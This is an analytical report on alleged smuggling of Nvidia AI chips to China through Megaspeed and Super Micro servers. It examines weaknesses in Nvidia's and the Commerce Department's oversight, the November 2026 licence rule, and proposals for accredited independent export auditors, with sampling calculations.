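The indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026 adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, to the case against Liaw and the former Super Micro manager Steven Chang. Prosecutors say Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Some of those customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive of taking part. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang, though Farrell reports they are investigating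 her alleged involvement.

Even if prosecutors prove all this, we still wouldn't know what share of the 136,000 chips went to China or what Nvidia's staff knew. The alleged scheme could involve a small part of those chips, or machines that were bought through fronts and never counted in that total.

Megaspeed told reporters that it complied with all relevant laws, including US export controls, and referred further questions to Nvidia, so a customer under suspicion was relying on its supplier to vouch for it. Megaspeed has since announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If Megaspeed chooses the auditor and the sites, the audit will have the same weaknesses as Nvidia's.

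### A sales ban that didn't stop deliveries

Nvidia did eventually put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, but the accounts of when it did so conflict:

| Source of the date | When Nvidia blocked Megaspeed |
|---|---|
| US Commerce and Justice Departments | June 2025 |
| Nvidia spokesman | June 2025 |
| Jensen Huang, to the Senate | July 2025 |
| Tim Teter, to two House committees | October 2025 |

The first date comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). That date is a month after Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed, and in the same month that BIS agents made their own visit. Whichever date is correct, Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed before November 2025, when, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips worth about $787 million.

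As a possible explanation, Teter indicated to Congress that Nvidia may not have told the server makers about the ban. In that case, the ban covered only Nvidia's direct sales, and Megaspeed could still get chips through server makers, its usual route. Some of the machines may also have been on order when the ban began. To stop these deliveries, a chip designer would have to send every server maker and distributor the names of the customer, its subsidiaries and its likely fronts, and ask each what it had yet to deliver.

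There are also two accounts of why Nvidia stopped doing business with Megaspeed. Huang told senators it was because Megaspeed would not open the boxes. Teter reportedly told the White House official it was because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. Both may have played a part, but a customer's refusal to open boxes is a red flag that the seller has to resolve, whereas a seller can drop a customer over bad publicity without believing that the customer has done anything wrong.

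Nvidia's statements in November 2025 are hard to reconcile with Huang's account. If he is right, Nvidia's inspectors had by then met with a refusal serious enough to justify a ban. Yet Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place. It also said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and had been told no.

To its credit, Nvidia blocked Megaspeed well before the government did. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List until November 2026. Even on Teter's date, Nvidia had acted about a year earlier, and no rule required it to wait for an official listing. The decision was sound, but Nvidia apparently did not make sure its partners carried it out.

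### The chief executive's conflict of interest

A chief executive can settle disputes between a company's sales and compliance staff, so an undisclosed personal tie between the chief executive and a customer would be a conflict of interest in customer screening.

There is no public evidence that he blocked an inspection or kept Megaspeed supplied. Teter testified that he told Huang "right away" about the proposed ban and that Huang "accepted it", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Huang said he learned of it "quite a bit later". If Teter's account is correct, the compliance decision went ahead despite the conflict of interest, but if Huang's is correct, Nvidia stopped selling to one of its largest customers in the region without its chief executive knowing.

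But Huang's relationship with the customer did affect how Nvidia used its lawyers. In 2025 he and two senior executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss the Singaporean government's investigation of her. Teter, the lawyer responsible for blocking suspicious customers, understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, then asked BIS questions that would interest Megaspeed. BIS officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation. Asked whether Huang had wanted this as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said that one "must consider the possibility".

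Companies usually handle such a conflict by having the executive declare it and stay out of decisions about the customer. Nvidia could not do this because Huang concealed the relationship from colleagues. Teter believes Huang withheld information from him, according to a summary by the House committee's Republican majority.

### From "no evidence" to an admission

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Prosecutors now allege that the $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China at about that time. He made a similar statement on 20 November 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Florida smuggling charges. On 3 December 2026 he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it".

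Nvidia could truthfully say that it had "no evidence" even if it had hardly looked. In a letter dated 1 June 2026 on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked what records Nvidia's audit committee had seen to support its "no evidence" statements, and whether it had commissioned any independent evaluation of export compliance, including by external auditors. She also pointed out that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner after the March indictment. Some of her evidence was weaker, such as a claim by Culper Research that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue. Culper is a short seller, so it profits when Nvidia's share price falls.

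Teter testified that the first internal concern about diversion he could recall at Nvidia "probably" involved Super Micro, and tentatively agreed that this was in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. He did not think it was the Liaw case. A concern is not evidence, so this does not show that Huang's public statements were false when he made them, but it does suggest that they were more confident than Nvidia's own lawyers had reason to be.

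In his carefully worded prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says that, as far as he knows, Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed" was sending them to China or planned to. Nvidia's direct customers are often server makers, so this claim may not cover companies like Megaspeed, although Huang separately said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. The claim also covers only what Nvidia believed, a narrower test than the EAR's definition of knowledge.

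### What the reforms change

Nvidia has announced or made several changes. It has created two posts, chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Huang is having the chief security officer report directly to him. Nvidia has shortened its list of approved customers in Asia and continues to make site visits. It has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

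| Reform | Who appoints and pays the checker | Who can overrule the checker | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Nvidia | Nvidia's management, while the customer can limit access | Nvidia, which decides what to pass on |
| Shorter list of approved customers | Nvidia | Nvidia's management | Nvidia, and server makers if it tells them |
| Compliance and intelligence posts | Nvidia | The chief executive, unless the board reserves that power | Management, and directors if they have direct access |
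| Security chief reporting to Huang | Nvidia | Huang | Huang |
| Board oversight committee | The board appoints, Nvidia pays | The full board | Directors |

The board committee is the most useful of these because only it clearly places someone above the chief executive. If its members had received the inspection reports in 2025, they could have asked for the missing warehouse total without Huang's approval. But directors rely on what employees send them, so the committee's value depends on whether the chief compliance officer can report to it without going through management, which Huang's statement does not specify. The board also reinstated Huang in November 2026, while its investigation was still running, which may make employees wary of bringing the board complaints about him.

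A chief compliance officer could take over some of Teter's conflicting duties. In 2025 he directed the ban, dealt with the customer's lawyer and contacted the government about the customer's affairs. A separate officer who did not also defend the company or its chief executive would find it easier to report that an inspection had failed. Giving the security chief direct access to Huang should speed up security decisions, but it does not address a conflict of interest involving Huang himself.

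The intelligence post could help Nvidia catch discrepancies like those in the Megaspeed case, which journalists and C4ADS found using trade data and company records that Nvidia could also have consulted. When Teter testified, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked him whether he was surprised that the media knew more about Nvidia's customers than Nvidia did (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript*, 2026). An intelligence team that compared import records with partners' sales reports every month might have noticed a shortfall of 50,000 chips before Bloomberg did.

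With fewer approved customers, Nvidia can spend more time on each, and a new front company will find it harder to buy. But server makers may relax their own checks on companies that are on the approved list. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, more than a year after the ban, so Nvidia needs to remove companies quickly as well as vet them carefully before adding them.

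These changes might not expose an employee who was helping a smuggler. Taiwanese authorities have detained an Nvidia employee, though detention is not proof of guilt, and one case would not show whether the problem is common. The Super Micro allegations show why companies have to consider the risk of insider help. An insider who knows how the seller selects sites and counts machines can help a customer prepare for an inspection, so the people who plan inspections should not also manage the customer's account.

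### Nvidia's defence and its critics

Nvidia's best argument is that it has limited control over chips once server makers have bought them. Huang told senators that diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That fits how the chips are sold, and in several prosecuted cases the alleged deception happened at least one sale away from Nvidia. The company can also point to several prospective Super Micro sales that, according to Teter, it blocked after looking into who would buy the servers.

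However, those blocked sales also weaken the argument, because they show that Nvidia can investigate a server maker's customers and refuse supply if it objects to what it finds. Nvidia has more power over server makers than they have over it, so it could require them to provide serial-number records and customer names as a condition of supply. It would still miss some front companies, but it would no longer have to estimate how many chips a known customer had bought.

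Lawmakers from both parties have criticised Nvidia's account. Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said there were "real questions" about whether the company had maintained basic export compliance systems. Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done or why it had stopped selling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Two days later, he told the Senate that he had learned only that week why the sales had stopped. Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia, and Nvidia had vouched for it in public, so its chief executive could be expected to know more about it than about most accounts.

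More evidence should emerge. Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott has asked Nvidia for all its records on Megaspeed, including compliance reports and board notes. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia about both Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of Super Micro servers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. Nvidia says it is cooperating. The most useful records would be the inspectors' original counts, with dates, addresses and serial numbers, because investigators could compare them with the server makers' sales.

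Huang now says that no company can stop smuggling alone and that industry and government have to work together. But the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its own inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). The Commerce and Justice Departments say that Justice took over the lead.

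## Is the US government an adequate outside check?

BIS earns nothing from chip sales, and unlike a seller, it can refuse a licence, demand records and restrict a buyer's access to every American supplier. But it inspects only a small share of exports, and an inspector general has found that its managers did not always ensure that planned inspections took place. Current and former officials also allege interference in smuggling investigations at the Commerce Department, which denies the allegation.

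### How BIS checks a buyer

BIS can examine a sale at three points. If the sale needs a licence, officials review the application before anything ships, usually with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. If they have doubts about the buyer, they can have someone visit it before they decide (a pre-licence check). After delivery, an officer can carry out a post-shipment verification.

A licence review costs little because officials do it from their desks, but most of what they read was written by the seller and the customer. A pre-licence check can establish that the buyer has staff and a building with enough electricity. Only a visit after delivery can confirm that the chips arrived, and it can't show whether they stay there after that day.

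Avellar and Grunewald describe how an inspection of a data centre should work. Before the visit, the company submits its licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the server racks and its delivery logs, and names everyone who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the list. Because of the replicas in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald add that inspectors should check the credentials of the people they meet, look for tampering on labels and test whether the machines work.

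An inspector can catch large-scale fraud by testing a random sample of servers. If a tenth of the servers in a hall are replicas, testing 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, since the chance of missing them all is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If only 1% are replicas, the inspector would have to test about 300 for a similar chance. The required sample is about the same for 10,000 servers as for 2,000. But the inspector has to choose which machines to test, from a list of every machine the buyer received.

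BIS often has no such list, since most buyers don't have to keep an inventory log. It could fix this by changing its rules. It already requires logs and six-monthly reports from Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centres it has approved in advance to receive chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it could extend this requirement.

American officers have no police powers abroad, so they generally need the host government's consent to inspect a company. When BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, Singaporean law enforcement officials took part, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. China has often been less willing to cooperate. Under a policy announced in October 2022, BIS can put a company on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties that BIS has been unable to confirm as genuine, if the company's government blocks a check for 60 days. After another 60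 days, BIS can add the company to the Entity List. This gives the company a reason to press its government for permission, but a server can easily be moved within those four months.

Host governments also expect help in return. Singapore asked the United States for assistance in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". That complaint appears in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline compiled from press reports and official statements. BIS will probably need help from Singapore's police again, so neglecting such requests could make later inspections harder.

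### How much BIS can inspect

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. That would have to cover everything the agency does, including writing rules, deciding licence applications and investigating exports of many goods besides chips. The request is less than a fifth of what Company-1 alone allegedly spent on Super Micro's servers. Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and that even $450 million would not fully close the gap.

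Travel is unlikely to be the main expense. If sending two officers to a data centre cost $20,000, a thousand visits would cost $20 million, or about 4% of the request. The harder parts are finding enough officers who can tell a working AI server from a replica, getting permission for each visit and having investigators free to follow up.

*When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026), an article by a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, reports that BIS carries out post-shipment verifications on less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. This figure covers all kinds of goods. A low rate is not necessarily a failure, because many exports are harmless and BIS can choose to check the ones that worry it.

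Still, random checks at that rate would do little to deter a seller from making one bad sale. Suppose BIS checked 1% of AI server shipments at random, and every check of a diverted shipment led to the maximum fine. A server maker with a 10% profit margin would break even on a bad sale if the chance of that fine were 5%, so a 1% chance would not deter it.

Repeated diversion is riskier because the chance of at least one check rises to 63% over 100 shipments. A smuggler could split those shipments evenly among ten front companies. The chance of at least one check would be the same, but a discovery might expose only a tenth of the shipments.

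BIS can do much better than random checks because AI chip sales are concentrated. One good inspection of a buyer like Company-1 or Megaspeed would cover hardware worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, while a thousand inspections of small buyers might cover less. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend reserving site visits for high-risk exports. BIS's limited capacity is therefore less of an excuse for missing the largest buyers, though focusing on them would still leave small resellers largely unchecked.

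### What the inspector general found

In June 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general published an audit of post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. According to the audit, BIS managers had not consistently ensured that staff carried out these verifications, or that supervisors reviewed and approved the completed ones on time. The inspector general also found weak supervision and too little accountability in the process.

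An inspection can lose its value if its report is reviewed late. If an officer reports a missing machine and no supervisor reads the report for months, the buyer can keep ordering from sellers who don't know the machine is missing.

The inspector general recommended that supervisors follow each verification from approval to closure and confirm that an investigation begins when the findings call for one. It also recommended that they report regularly to BIS's leadership on open verifications and on what the agency has done about unsatisfactory results. Salehi writes that BIS agreed with the recommendations and is working on them.

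Salehi does not report how many verifications were late or never happened, so the findings show poor management but not how many diversions BIS missed as a result. Tracking open cases and enforcing deadlines costs very little compared with hiring inspectors, so a shortage of money does not fully explain the problem, and a larger budget alone would not have solved it.

The audit covered exports openly sent to China and Hong Kong, whereas the alleged AI chip smugglers mostly declared buyers in other countries. The audit became more relevant to AI chips once BIS made it possible to license H200 sales to China. BIS can attach any conditions to those licences, but somebody has to check whether the buyer follows them.

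Salehi expects the audit to make BIS scrutinise exporters more closely, and advises exporters to be able to show how they approved each customer and who dealt with any concerns. If sellers take that advice, the audit could also improve their own checks.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had already asked for much stricter verification. They wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 23 March 2026, a few days after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, and objected to licensing decisions based on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

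They asked Lutnick to pause and review all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They wrote that BIS should not renew any of these licences until it had verified the end users independently and in person. They also wanted future licences for the Southeast Asian intermediaries to include commitments that an independent party could audit, with buyers automatically losing their licences after a verified breach.

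Automatic revocation is the best of these ideas, because a company cannot lobby an official to overlook a breach if the official has no choice. In-person verification helps only if the inspection is good, and a BIS officer had already visited Company-1 three months earlier. The proposal also had a large gap, because most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand did not need a licence in March and so had none to pause.

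### Did officials obstruct smuggling investigations?

BIS's investigators don't answer to a sales department, but their leaders are political appointees. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, oversees both licensing and enforcement and reports to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The most detailed allegations concern Megaspeed and come from a New York Times report of 9 November 2026 by Ana Swanson and Devlin Barrett, which relied on unnamed sources, including current and former officials. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) contains a long excerpt.

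In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents investigating Megaspeed to say that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents were alarmed that he had used their superior's name. They declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following procedure strictly, according to a Commerce official whose account Stanciuc relays. Some officials nevertheless thought that Kessler's contact with Nvidia had broken procedure and might taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work, and later took over.

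Sources quoted by the Times said officials transferred the case quickly to protect it from any suspicion of undue influence. Their account doesn't suggest that Nvidia got the investigation stopped, and Megaspeed has more to fear from a criminal investigation than from a civil one. It is more worrying that, before the transfer, Nvidia could apparently tell investigators that the head of their agency had approved its approach to them, even though it had supplied the suspect.

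The Commerce and Justice Departments did not mention Teter's email or a pause in their joint statement of 17 November. They said that BIS opened the investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity, and that Justice took the lead after the June 2025 inspection. The Times dates the pause to late 2025, which may be consistent with the statement, because the departments did not say how soon after the inspection Justice took over.

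The investigators may also have faced limits on whom they could talk to. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which draws on other outlets' reporting, says they were told in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, weeks after Teter had telephoned him. They were separately ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. The Commerce Department has not said who gave the instruction about Nvidia or on what authority.

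Both orders could have innocent explanations. Agencies often use a single point of contact with a company so that staff do not contradict one another, and keeping a suspect's name quiet can protect a case. YAC News cautions that the sequence of events does not prove that Teter's call led to the restriction. But if the account is right, agents who needed information from Nvidia had to go through an official who had been talking to its lawyer.

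A BIS spokesman responded that the agency "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments.

The broadest allegation came on 3 December, in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). According to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025, and interference from Lutnick and others frustrated investigators so much that they began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," an unnamed former official said.

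A spokesperson for Lutnick told CBS that the allegations were "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). The previous month, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported that some former Commerce officials had complained of "micromanaging" and alleged failures to act on evidence of smuggling.

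Readers can't judge how much an anonymous official saw, and former employees may have grievances against the people who ran their department. The Times and CBS may also have spoken to some of the same people. But most of the claims can be checked. BIS's case files should record when agents opened each investigation, when it stopped and who approved stopping it, and Teter's emails can be searched for any mention of Kessler's permission.

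The two departments said in their joint statement that prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that penalties in export control cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. These figures are evidence against a general refusal to enforce the rules, but not against the specific allegation, because cases that ended inside Commerce would never have produced a defendant or a fine. If agents did take their evidence to the FBI, the number of prosecutions could even have risen while Commerce blocked its own investigations. Two of the largest recent penalties, against Applied Materials and Cadence, did not involve smuggled AI servers.

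Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the Megaspeed case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Lutnick was due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

### What the November licence rule changes

In November 2026, BIS introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It wanted to prevent diversion and to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. A licence review can therefore consider who will use the chips as well as where they will be. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are reportedly exempt.

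For an ordinary cloud company in Malaysia with no Chinese parent, the rule moves the decision to BIS, but much of the work of screening stays with the seller:

| Part of the sale | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to ship | The seller | BIS, after the seller applies |
| Gathering information about the buyer | The seller, mostly from the buyer | The same, though BIS can ask for more or visit |
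| An unresolved doubt | The seller judges whether the explanation is good enough | BIS can refuse the licence or attach conditions |
| Comparing orders placed with different sellers | BIS, from export filings | BIS, from licence applications before shipment |
| Checking the chips after delivery | Nobody, unless BIS chooses the site | The same, unless the licence requires more |

The most useful change is that a sale now needs an official's approval. Super Micro's compliance team could hold Company-1's shipments, but prosecutors say insiders pressured the team to release them. A sales executive can't release a shipment that BIS has not licensed.

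BIS can also add up a buyer's orders from different sellers before they ship. Nvidia reportedly undercounted its partners' sales to Megaspeed by 50,000 chips. If every server maker had needed a licence for each of those sales, BIS would have had its own record of them. It would still have missed purchases through front companies, unless it found out who was behind those companies.

The rule helps less against false information, because a forged lease could fool a licensing officer as easily as a compliance officer. Smugglers can also still declare a buyer in a country the rule doesn't cover.

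Some sellers worry about delay. Richard Rudometkin is head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he said that honest customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". Still, he supported extra safeguards if they got products to the right people, and he said it was too early to know how much business would slow down.

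Delay costs sellers money, because AI servers lose value quickly and a customer may turn to a supplier that does not need an American licence. If applications pile up, BIS may also face pressure to approve them without much scrutiny, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

But a seller's assurance that it has vetted a customer does not justify skipping the review. Company-1 passed Super Micro's audits, and Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner. A thorough file from the seller should speed up BIS's review, and BIS could prioritize established buyers that keep inventory logs and accept inspections.

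The licence requirement also gives BIS bargaining power. Rudometkin said his company would adopt Nvidia's monitoring software if promising to do so helped its customers get approved. A seller that asks for monitoring may lose the sale to a less demanding competitor, but BIS can demand it of every seller.

It is uncertain how long the rule will last. Martin reports that Nvidia has encouraged Congress to pass a law authorising the remote-access rules. Without such a law, BIS could loosen them by itself, as it did with the rules for the United Arab Emirates in July.

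### What protects the inspector?

BIS's greatest advantage over a seller is that it can bind every seller. When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, server makers could apparently continue. If BIS had put Megaspeed on the Entity List, they would all have needed a licence to supply it.

BIS was slow to use this power. The listing came roughly 17 months after BIS agents inspected Megaspeed, and the $787 million worth of chips described earlier arrived in the meantime. Officials may not have had enough evidence for a listing, or may have worried that it would disrupt the criminal investigation. A desire to keep the investigation secret is a weaker explanation, since agents had already interviewed Alice Huang.

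BIS could automatically suspend further sales to any buyer that fails an inspection or refuses to open a box, until an officer has resolved the problem. An official who wanted the sales to continue would then have to sign a decision to lift the suspension, rather than leave the case unresolved.

Companies will always need to talk to BIS about its rules, and often about suspicious customers, so banning contact would do more harm than good. But officials could log every conversation with a company about an open investigation, and anyone who pauses or narrows a case could be required to explain why in writing. Copies of these records should go to the inspector general, who does not report to the head of BIS. Investigators also need a formal way to take a blocked case to the FBI or the Justice Department, so that a referral does not depend on an agent's willingness to go around a superior.

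BIS could also publish how many inspections it requests each year, how many are refused or delayed by host governments, how many buyers fail and what it does about those buyers. Congress could then see whether the inspections are happening without waiting for an audit or an anonymous official, and yearly totals would not warn any particular buyer.

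## How would independent export auditors work?

BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and it carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide across all controlled products. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, 2026) argues that private inspectors could do much of this work. BIS would accredit the inspectors, and the companies that import the chips would pay them. The proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and BIS has not adopted it.

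### From accreditation to penalty

BIS would first decide which exports need an auditor. Aarne and Grunewald have AI chips and chipmaking machines in mind. For chips, the auditor would mainly check who has them and whether anyone has moved them illegally. Smugglers rarely move chipmaking machines across borders, so for those the auditor would check who is using them and for what.

BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence. Alternatively, it could create a licence exception for buyers who hire an approved auditor. An exception would encourage buyers to get audited because it would spare them the wait for a licence. When the proposal came out in March 2026, however, an ordinary cloud company in Malaysia needed no licence, so an exception would have given it no reason to hire an auditor. Under the November 2026 rule, such companies in Malaysia and four other countries do need a licence,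 and BIS could now let established buyers there choose between applying for one and hiring an auditor.

Some sales would still escape an audit. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter only has to report sales to exempt buyers with a US headquarters or parent. A sale like Lenovo's to Hao Global would not trigger an audit either, because it looked domestic.

To become an auditor, a firm would apply to BIS for accreditation and submit an audit plan for approval. Aarne and Grunewald suggest the Big Four accountancy firms, testing companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, manufacturers, and new specialist firms. They would let any that met BIS's standards compete on efficiency. Manufacturers are an odd choice, because a server maker that audited the buyers of its own servers would in effect be policing itself, and one that audited a rival's customers would learn a lot about the rival's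 business. BIS could avoid both problems by barring any auditor with a commercial interest in the chips.

The importer, rather than the seller, would then choose an accredited firm and pay it. Steven Chang, who allegedly arranged for a friendly colleague to inspect Company-1, would have had no say in who did the inspection. But Company-1 would have chosen its own auditor, and a buyer that plans to divert chips has even more reason than a seller to want a lenient one. The scheme therefore depends on auditors being willing to report the clients that pay them.

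The auditor's basic method would be to make an unpredictable visit to the data centre, check that the number of servers matches expectations, and pick a few at random for closer inspection. Aarne and Grunewald would also let auditors develop cheaper methods.

If the auditor found evidence of a violation, it would report this to BIS, which would then need to warn the sellers quickly. Otherwise the finding could go to waste, as Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed apparently did. A warning would also make it very hard for a seller to claim later that it did not know.

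In their published summary, Aarne and Grunewald say BIS could penalise an auditor that fails to carry out its approved plan. An auditor that followed the plan but was fooled would apparently face no penalty. That is fair to honest auditors, but it makes the plan's contents very important. A plan that required only counting boxes and comparing labels would have protected whoever inspected Company-1's warehouses in August 2025 from a penalty.

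BIS could write the important tests into every audit plan, such as switching on machines that the auditor has chosen, and punish auditors who skip them. This would probably work better than fining auditors for every diversion they miss. Such fines would make auditors look harder, but a firm that earns a few thousand dollars from a visit can't take on much liability for hardware worth hundreds of millions, so few firms might apply.

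### How many visits, and at what cost?

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if larger sites receive more visits. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

The number of visits is plausible if the chips are concentrated in large data centres. Seventy visits a month is 420 in six months. If the million chips were spread evenly over 140 sites, each site would get three visits on average. With visits at random moments, the chance that a particular site gets none is e⁻³, or about 5%. If the same chips were spread over 1,000 sites, a particular site would have only a 34% chance of a visit, and raising that to 95% would take about 500 visits a month. This assumes that any visit to a site with missing chips exposes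 the loss.

The $2.5 million cost estimate looks low. At 840 visits a year, it comes to about $3,000 a visit, which might pay for a local inspector's day but not for two engineers to fly in and test servers. Aarne and Grunewald call their figure an upper bound because auditors would have an incentive to find cheaper methods. But even at $20,000 a visit, the total would be about $17 million, or 0.03% of the $50 billion that their figures imply a million chips would cost. Their conclusion that audits are cheap compared with the chips would therefore hold even if the estimate is much too low.

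BIS would struggle to make these 840 visits itself, since that is more than half the checks it now does in a year for all goods.

Cheap audits create a problem for the proposal, which relies on competition between audit firms. A market worth $2.5 million a year for each million chips is tiny for a Big Four firm and may support only one or two specialists. BIS would then find it awkward to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

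### How many chips to test

If a fraction f of a site's chips is missing, a random sample of n chips has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of including none of the missing ones. With 5% missing, an auditor who checks 60 chips has about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

This assumes that the inspector recognises a gap when looking at one. If a replica fills every gap and the inspector recognises only a fraction r of replicas, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − rf)ⁿ:

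| Replicas the inspector recognises | Chance that 60 checks detect a 5% loss | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 59 |
| Half | 78% | 119 |
| One in five | 45% | 299 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

An inspector who recognises only one replica in five has to test five times as many machines to be as likely to catch one as an inspector who recognises them all. Five separate visits with 60 checks each would also work, but only if the inspector's mistakes are independent from one visit to the next. An inspector who misses replicas because they read only the labels will miss them on every visit.

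A better test would therefore help more than a bigger sample. Avellar and Grunewald point out that each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, which it can use to prove its identity once someone powers it on. They suggest screening chips by serial number first, then using the key to confirm their identity. The cryptographic check takes longer, but a replica labeled with the correct serial number would fail it.

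The estimate of 70 inspections a month is also less reliable if inspectors often fail to recognize diversions. If each visit has only a 45% chance of exposing a diversion, an average of three visits gives about a 74% chance of catching it, compared with 95% if every visit would expose it.

Which chips the inspector checks also matters. AI servers usually hold eight chips each, and a smuggler is likely to take whole servers, so an inspector who checks all 64 chips in eight servers has tested only eight independent items. If 5% of the servers are gone, the chance of detection is about 34%. Checking one chip in each of 60 servers would make detection far more likely.

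### The methods an auditor could use

Avellar and Grunewald rate each method by how well it would detect a violation and how much access it needs. "High" effectiveness means the method is difficult to evade even for a well-resourced buyer linked to a state. "Medium" means a sophisticated buyer can get around it, and "low" means a moderately resourced buyer can defeat it alone. A method is "invasive" if it requires entry to the premises or access to sensitive commercial information.

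| Method | What the auditor does | Effectiveness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Follows a sample of chips through shipping and sales records | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Visits and examines the machines | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Watches through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough | Directs a staff member who carries a camera | Medium | Relatively invasive |
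| Random return request | Asks the owner to send in particular chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| Audit of KYC work | Reviews the seller's checks on its customers | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audit of cloud capacity | Reviews how much computing power customers receive | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald also give a high rating to estimating a chip's location from how quickly it answers messages, which doesn't need an auditor on site.

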